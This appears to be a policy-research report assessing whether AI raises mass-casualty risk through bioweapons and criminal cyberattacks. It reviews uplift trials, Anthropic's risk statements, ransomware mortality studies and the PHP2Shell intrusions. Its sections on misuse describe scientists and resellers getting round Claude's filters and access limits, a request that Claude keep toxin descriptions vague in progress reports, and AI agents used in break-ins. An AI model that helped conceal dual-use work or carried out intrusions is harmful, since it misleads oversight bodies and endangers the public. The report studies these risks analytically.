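Everyone received the key scientific paper for the one set where AI did not help. Participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, too close to count as a difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper meant no one had to find the right source, the task where AI would have helped most. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the comparison less reliable. But if this explanation is right, AI helps an attacker less when they already know what to read.

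The most recent planning study, run in November by the AI company Reflection, had a narrower aim. It tested whether Reflection's model Beam would give a novice more help than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in planning how to re-create a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its result as not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Comparing two models can show a company how much its own release would add to the danger, but not whether both models already give novices too much help.

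### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

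The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was largest for growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

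The trial gives Ouagrham-Gormley's argument mixed support. Only nine of 153 people completed the central tasks, so a good laboratory and unlimited reading were not enough for most beginners. But more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests people can pick up some tacit skills from videos. As the weeks passed, people with AI lost some faith in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

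A real attacker's task would be harder in several ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to hide, carry out the tasks as one continuous project, or turn a virus into a weapon. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks or start with more than a beginner's knowledge.

### What the 2025 results say about current models

A null result can mean that AI made no difference or that the trial was too small to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. The result is good evidence that chatbots had not turned beginners into competent virologists by mid-2025, but only weak evidence that they had not doubled a beginner's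 small chance of success.

The models have also changed since then, and some of the reasons for failure in 2025 probably matter less now. For example, participants often got wrong answers about which materials to use, and more capable models should make fewer such mistakes. Better models help less when a user has unsteady hands, though they may become better at using photographs or video to guide the user. The result is therefore likely to be most out of date for the parts of the work that depend on information. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

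The gap between on-screen and laboratory results has probably lasted better. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on screen using models from about the same period as those in the laboratory study, where the benefit was small and uncertain. Without laboratory evidence, a model's high score on a biology test does not establish that a beginner could now make a weapon. More such evidence may come soon, as Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

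People with some training in biology may be a greater concern than beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in the subject may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found no sign that more experienced participants benefited more, but nearly all the participants in their study were close to beginners. Aum's scientists had more training than most of the people in these experiments, and no public trial has given a team like theirs access to the models of late 2026.

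AI may also do some of the work itself. The same review reports that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, beat the typical human expert at several computer-based tasks, including laboratory automation. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND researchers are studying whether such agents lower the expertise needed to make biological weapons. A person who can hand the work to an automated laboratory needs less manual skill but still has to get access to the laboratory, and its operator may notice what the person is making.

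### How Anthropic's assessment has changed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it described as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*). Small trials run by the company had influenced the decision. Zhang and colleagues say these trials found notable uplift for novices, but that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

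Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of its models contributing to an attack with known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". For new types, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, it rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty. It judged that Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce such weapons, and could not give novices enough help to produce them.

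By September Anthropic was less confident. It said its tests had clearly shown that the 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain". It had therefore released its newest models, including Claude Fable 5, with tighter restrictions on biology.

This change is important but easy to exaggerate. Anthropic said it can no longer rule out that its models could meaningfully help with a biological attack, which is a weaker claim than saying they can enable one. The statement is about sophisticated users, so it doesn't contradict the finding that novices gained little in the laboratory. The February ratings took account of safeguards, while the September statement is about what the models can do without them.

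### Five cases with no established purpose

The September report also described five researchers or groups who had used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. They were working scientists, several in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

Three of the cases involved viruses. In one, Claude's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on changes that could make a virus spread more easily or evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimated that the help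 was limited and mostly clerical. In the third, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour for a project to weaken a virus related to smallpox. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

The other two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, mainly as part of drug discovery. Claude's filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds. One of these researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

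Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this was. The virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes the retired virologist Marc Eloit, who had seen no example of work that scientists could not have done without AI, but thought AI put such methods within reach of more people. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme.

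Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of risky virology, objects that conscientious researchers would not hide who they were or try to get around Anthropic's controls, as all five had. This is a fair reason for suspicion but not a strong one, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, and even a scientist with an innocent project would have had to hide who they were. The instruction to keep progress reports vague is harder to explain this way.

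Anthropic has an interest in how people read these cases. It argues that advanced biological capabilities can be provided safely only through programmes for trusted users, which would also let it keep selling them to scientists. Reporting misuse makes the company look vigilant, and outsiders can't check its account while the names remain secret. But the report includes some details that embarrass the company, such as the grant application that Claude wrote in an hour. Anthropic also says it found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, and that most were ordinary civilian science.

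Others worried more about who was making the decisions. The physician Céline Gounder pointed out that Anthropic had acted without any legal requirement (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Common Dreams quotes a similar complaint from Greg Casar, a member of Congress, who said the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

The cases are weak evidence about terrorism, because scientists in state-supported programmes have the colleagues, equipment and legal cover that Aum lacked. Anthropic does not see the cases as a sign that an attack is imminent. In the same week, Google disclosed something closer to the popular idea of a bioterrorist. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* reports that someone had tried to get Gemini to provide a complete guide to making "weaponised biological agents". Such a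 blunt request is good evidence of interest, but it suggests an amateur, and most of the work would remain even with a guide.

### What a criminal could contribute

Even if AI gave an attacker all the necessary knowledge, the attacker would still need materials. Criminals could supply them, as a thief supplied the dynamite for the Madrid bombings. This is more plausible for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because drug producers already divert controlled chemicals and have practical experience of illegal chemistry. There is little sign of a similar market in dangerous microbes. In either case, the theft or smuggling would count as criminal misuse of AI only if AI had made it possible.

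Money is a less convincing way for crime to remove these obstacles. AI-assisted fraud could pay for equipment that a small group could not otherwise afford, but Aum was rich and still failed with biological weapons. It also bought much of what it needed through companies it controlled. Criminals might help a poorer group with false identities or front companies, but more people would then know about the plan.

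Criminals are better placed to sell access to AI than anything else. As companies restrict what ordinary accounts can ask about biology, the accounts of approved scientists will become more valuable to thieves. Anthropic said in its February report that it manually vets users before exempting them from its filters. A criminal who hijacked an exempt account could sell access that an ordinary subscription does not provide. That access would be worth buying only while closed models were clearly better at biology than downloadable ones, and only if the buyer had the skill to use the answers.

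There is no documented case in which a criminal provided a terrorist with AI help for a chemical or biological weapon. The closest are two of Anthropic's five cases, in which resellers gave scientists covert access to Claude, but nobody has identified a terrorist among the resellers' customers.

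## Whether cyberattacks for profit can cause mass deaths

Criminals could also cause a catastrophe on their own. For example, ransomware (software that locks computers until the victim pays) could leave hospital staff without records, scans or test results. Economists have estimated how many patients die in such attacks.

### Deaths during attacks on hospitals

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best estimate of how ransomware attacks on hospitals affect patient deaths. It combines a list of attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It focuses on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because an attacked hospital diverts ambulances and may then admit a different mix of people. It compares these patients with others at hospitals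 attacked at least five weeks later. The death rate in hospital rose by 34–38% during an attack.

This implies that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies. An earlier version of the work estimated 42 to 67.

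The estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay also used other hospitals in the same state as the comparison, and the increase was only about 21% and narrowly missed statistical significance. They found no similar increase in deaths up to 30 days after discharge, so some patients may have died only slightly sooner than they would have anyway. But the data leave out most people under 65, as well as older people with Medicare cover through a private insurer, so the true total could be well above 76.

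The draft covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. If the published estimate is based on about the same numbers, each attack killed about one Medicare patient on average. The largest attack hit 22 hospitals, and at the average rate per hospital it would have killed about ten. To kill fifty Medicare patients, and so reach the lower threshold for a catastrophe, an attack would have to hit more than a hundred hospitals at once. It would take fewer hospitals if we counted other patients too.

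Connecting a particular death with a cyberattack is much harder. In June 2024 a ransomware attack disabled Synnovis, a firm that runs laboratories for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. King's College Hospital's managers later confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. According to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal (2025) described this as the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments and, according to The Independent, harmed about 170 patients, most of them slightly.

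### How delays add up

Straw and colleagues identify two groups of patients who are especially at risk. Some, such as people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, need treatment within minutes or hours. Others, including people with cancer or diabetes, depend on digital systems for regular care and can deteriorate quickly without that care.

An attack may also harm patients at nearby hospitals. In one study that Straw and colleagues cite, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near the one attacked. That result comes from a single attack and probably few patients. McGlave and colleagues studied many attacks and found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals.

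A doctor often can't tell whether a patient would have lived with a faster scan, so even when researchers can estimate the total number of deaths, they can't identify most of the victims. Seventy deaths spread over six years and dozens of attacks are as great a loss as seventy deaths in one bombing, but they are not a single catastrophic attack.

Ransomware attacks on hospitals are not terrorism, even when a gang exploits the danger to patients to get its ransom. McGlave and colleagues cite documents showing that a large ransomware group deliberately targeted health care during the COVID-19 pandemic.

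Neighbouring hospitals probably keep the death toll down. In the first week of an attack, the affected hospital treated 17–25% fewer patients, and others nearby took in nearly all the emergency patients it no longer treated. They could not do this if the same attack had disabled them too. Long attacks are also more dangerous than short ones. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) reports that, among 284 surveyed people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals, 59% were confident that their hospitals could operate safely for a day without their main electronic records, but only 14% were confident about three days.

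Deaths could therefore rise faster than the number of hospitals attacked. An attack that disabled every hospital in a region for a week might kill fifty people even if the region had far fewer than a hundred hospitals.

### The Colonial Pipeline attack

In May 2021 criminals used ransomware made by a group called DarkSide against Colonial Pipeline, which supplied roughly 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, the attack led to fuel shortages, higher prices and a state of emergency in 17 states.

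DarkSide quickly tried to distance itself from the results. "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society," it said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2021). It promised to check the companies that its affiliates, the partners who used its software and gave it a share of the ransom, wanted to attack in future. In this case the affiliate apparently took 85% and DarkSide 15%, according to a cryptocurrency-tracking firm's analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

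Within weeks, the American authorities seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial had paid, which matched the affiliate's share. DarkSide announced that it was retiring and cited pressure from US law enforcement as one of its reasons. The announcement may not mean much, since hackers can easily return under another name. But the episode suggests that criminals who want money also want to avoid becoming a government's main target.

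Gangs' caution protects hospitals much less. The research firm Comparitech confirmed 134 ransomware attacks on American health-care providers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026). Some gangs seem willing to risk a few deaths that nobody can easily trace to them. Queues at petrol stations in several states brought DarkSide far more attention than a delayed blood test would have. If gangs mainly fear attention, their caution makes a deliberate mass killing unlikely but does little to prevent scattered deaths.

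### When caution is not enough

Even a cautious gang can't fully control what happens after it breaks in. Colonial said it had taken some systems offline itself to contain the attack, so the damage depended partly on how the victim reacted. The attackers may not have expected to interrupt the fuel supply.

A mistake in widely used software can also affect many hospitals at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals that day. They measured disrupted computer services rather than deaths. A criminal who broke into a similar supplier might accidentally cause a failure on that scale.

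Malicious software can spread well beyond its intended victims. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* notes that the WannaCry ransomware was not originally aimed at health care, but it hit 50 British hospitals in 2017 and led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea, so WannaCry is not a clear example of ordinary crime. The affected hospitals had a higher mortality index that year, according to *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*. WannaCry probably did not cause much of the difference, because a disruption lasting days is unlikely to change a full year's figures much. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems.

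The possibility most relevant to terrorism is that someone rents ransomware to cause damage rather than to make money. A person who doesn't care about the ransom can refuse to unlock the victim's files. DarkSide's promise to check targets might stop an affiliate from attacking a hospital openly, but an affiliate could lie about the target. An extremist who killed many people with rented ransomware would be an example of the transfer route, but nobody has identified one in the attacks described above.

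### More attackers, faster attacks and wider reach

AI could increase the number of people able to carry out ransomware attacks. If each attack still killed about one Medicare patient, doubling the number of attacks would double the deaths, but the deaths would remain scattered. There would also be more inexperienced attackers, who might be more likely to disable something they did not understand.

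Defenders need time to notice a break-in and disconnect the affected computers. If AI lets attackers finish before anyone notices, more attacks will disable a hospital's systems. Gangs could also use the time they save to attack several hospitals at once.

Cyberattacks for profit would be most likely to cause a catastrophe, rather than scattered deaths, if a single attack hit many organizations at once. In one break-in, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used AI agents to steal data from about 200 customers of a single software supplier. They did not shut down essential services, but a similar attack that disabled the customers' computers could do much more harm.

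In November, researchers at the security firm CloudSEK described an unprotected server belonging to an affiliate of Rhysida, a group that rents out ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* reports that the affiliate used an open-source AI coding agent to look for ways into victims' systems, build tools and keep the operation going. The victims were in Brazil, Europe, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the stolen data included files from health-care organisations.

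People still chose the targets and controlled the most sensitive actions. As long as they do, a gang's fear of attention can influence what it attacks. A gang that let AI agents choose targets could hit a hospital or a power company without anyone deciding to. The server is evidence about only one affiliate, though, and CloudSEK could not have learned from it whether the same person would have managed as many attacks without AI.

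The SaferAI models suggest that AI makes cyberattacks more damaging overall, but they do not estimate deaths.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, became a test of how quickly attackers could exploit a widespread weakness. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a server. Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz found them in August with help from an OpenAI project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

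Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* credits OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering the vulnerability. PHP's maintainers, a team with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not thought it urgent. AI helped show how dangerous it was, which gave defenders a chance to fix it before attackers exploited it.

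They nearly lost that advantage. The maintainers planned to release the fixes on 21 October, but information about the flaws leaked the day before. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that Calif also published a video of its demonstration by mistake. Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, before the leak and the video. French public bodies, the Dutch cybersecurity centre and others took their websites offline until they could install the fixes.

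The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws soon after the fixes came out, but many were probably harmless. In a sample that Fastly collected, senders labeled about a third of the traffic from tools named after PHP2Shell as defensive work, such as security teams checking whether a server was safe. Attackers could use the same label.

Serious break-ins followed. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* describes an operation that the security firm Dream uncovered on 25 October. The attackers scanned 19,000 devices in four countries, found 240 vulnerable ones and took control of 24. They then broke into a network connected with the US government. Dream found signs that they had used AI tools, including Claude Code. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning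 Activity* (2026) describes a separate case, also with signs of AI agents, in which attackers reached log-in secrets at a European government body.

Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Check Point Gateways to Deploy TSGA Backdoor* reports that in another campaign, which began on 30 October, attackers used the flaws to get into organisations, mainly in Israel. They erased the organisations' files and left a note with a political theme. The security company Check Point could not establish who was responsible and did not rule out that the attackers had planted misleading clues.

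None of these accounts mentions a death or a ransom demand. The attackers seem to have wanted secrets or destruction, and the best guess is that those in the American case worked for a state. The Israeli campaign comes closest to terrorism because of its political note, but erasing files is far less serious than killing people. There is also no sign that those attackers bought anything from criminals. Once a flaw is public, people who want to destroy things can exploit it themselves, which weakens the case for the transfer route in cyberattacks.

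PHP2Shell also shows that the number of vulnerable computers does not reliably predict the number of victims. A Dream researcher told Cybernews that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably, with only about 10% of attempts working even under good conditions. More capable AI could raise that share.

The danger has not passed. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fixes. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security company, warned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins are usually discovered weeks or months later. Criminals may therefore have already used PHP2Shell to break into a hospital whose staff have not yet noticed.

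### A separate danger

Criminals' cyberattacks have killed people and could kill many more, but on present evidence this danger is separate from terrorism. Governments might reasonably spend as much on preventing a ransomware attack that could kill two hundred patients as on preventing a terrorist attack that could kill the same number of people. Better backups would help against both criminals and terrorists.

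The most useful new evidence about health systems would be a count of deaths after an attack that disabled several neighbouring hospitals for days. A toll well above one or two deaths per hospital would suggest that the averages from 2016 to 2021 understate the danger of a large attack. If the toll stayed low, emergency planning might be working better than hospitals expect. McDill (2026) reports in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. The study should help show what happens when patients have few alternatives nearby.

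Researchers would need to compare deaths during a long power cut caused by criminals with deaths in the same area at normal times, allowing for the weather. For an attack on a water company, they would need to establish whether it made the supply unsafe or cut it off, or only disrupted billing. Evidence that AI had helped a gang cause such a power or water failure would make a catastrophic crime more plausible. It would support the transfer route only if the attacker was an extremist who had depended on help from criminals using AI.
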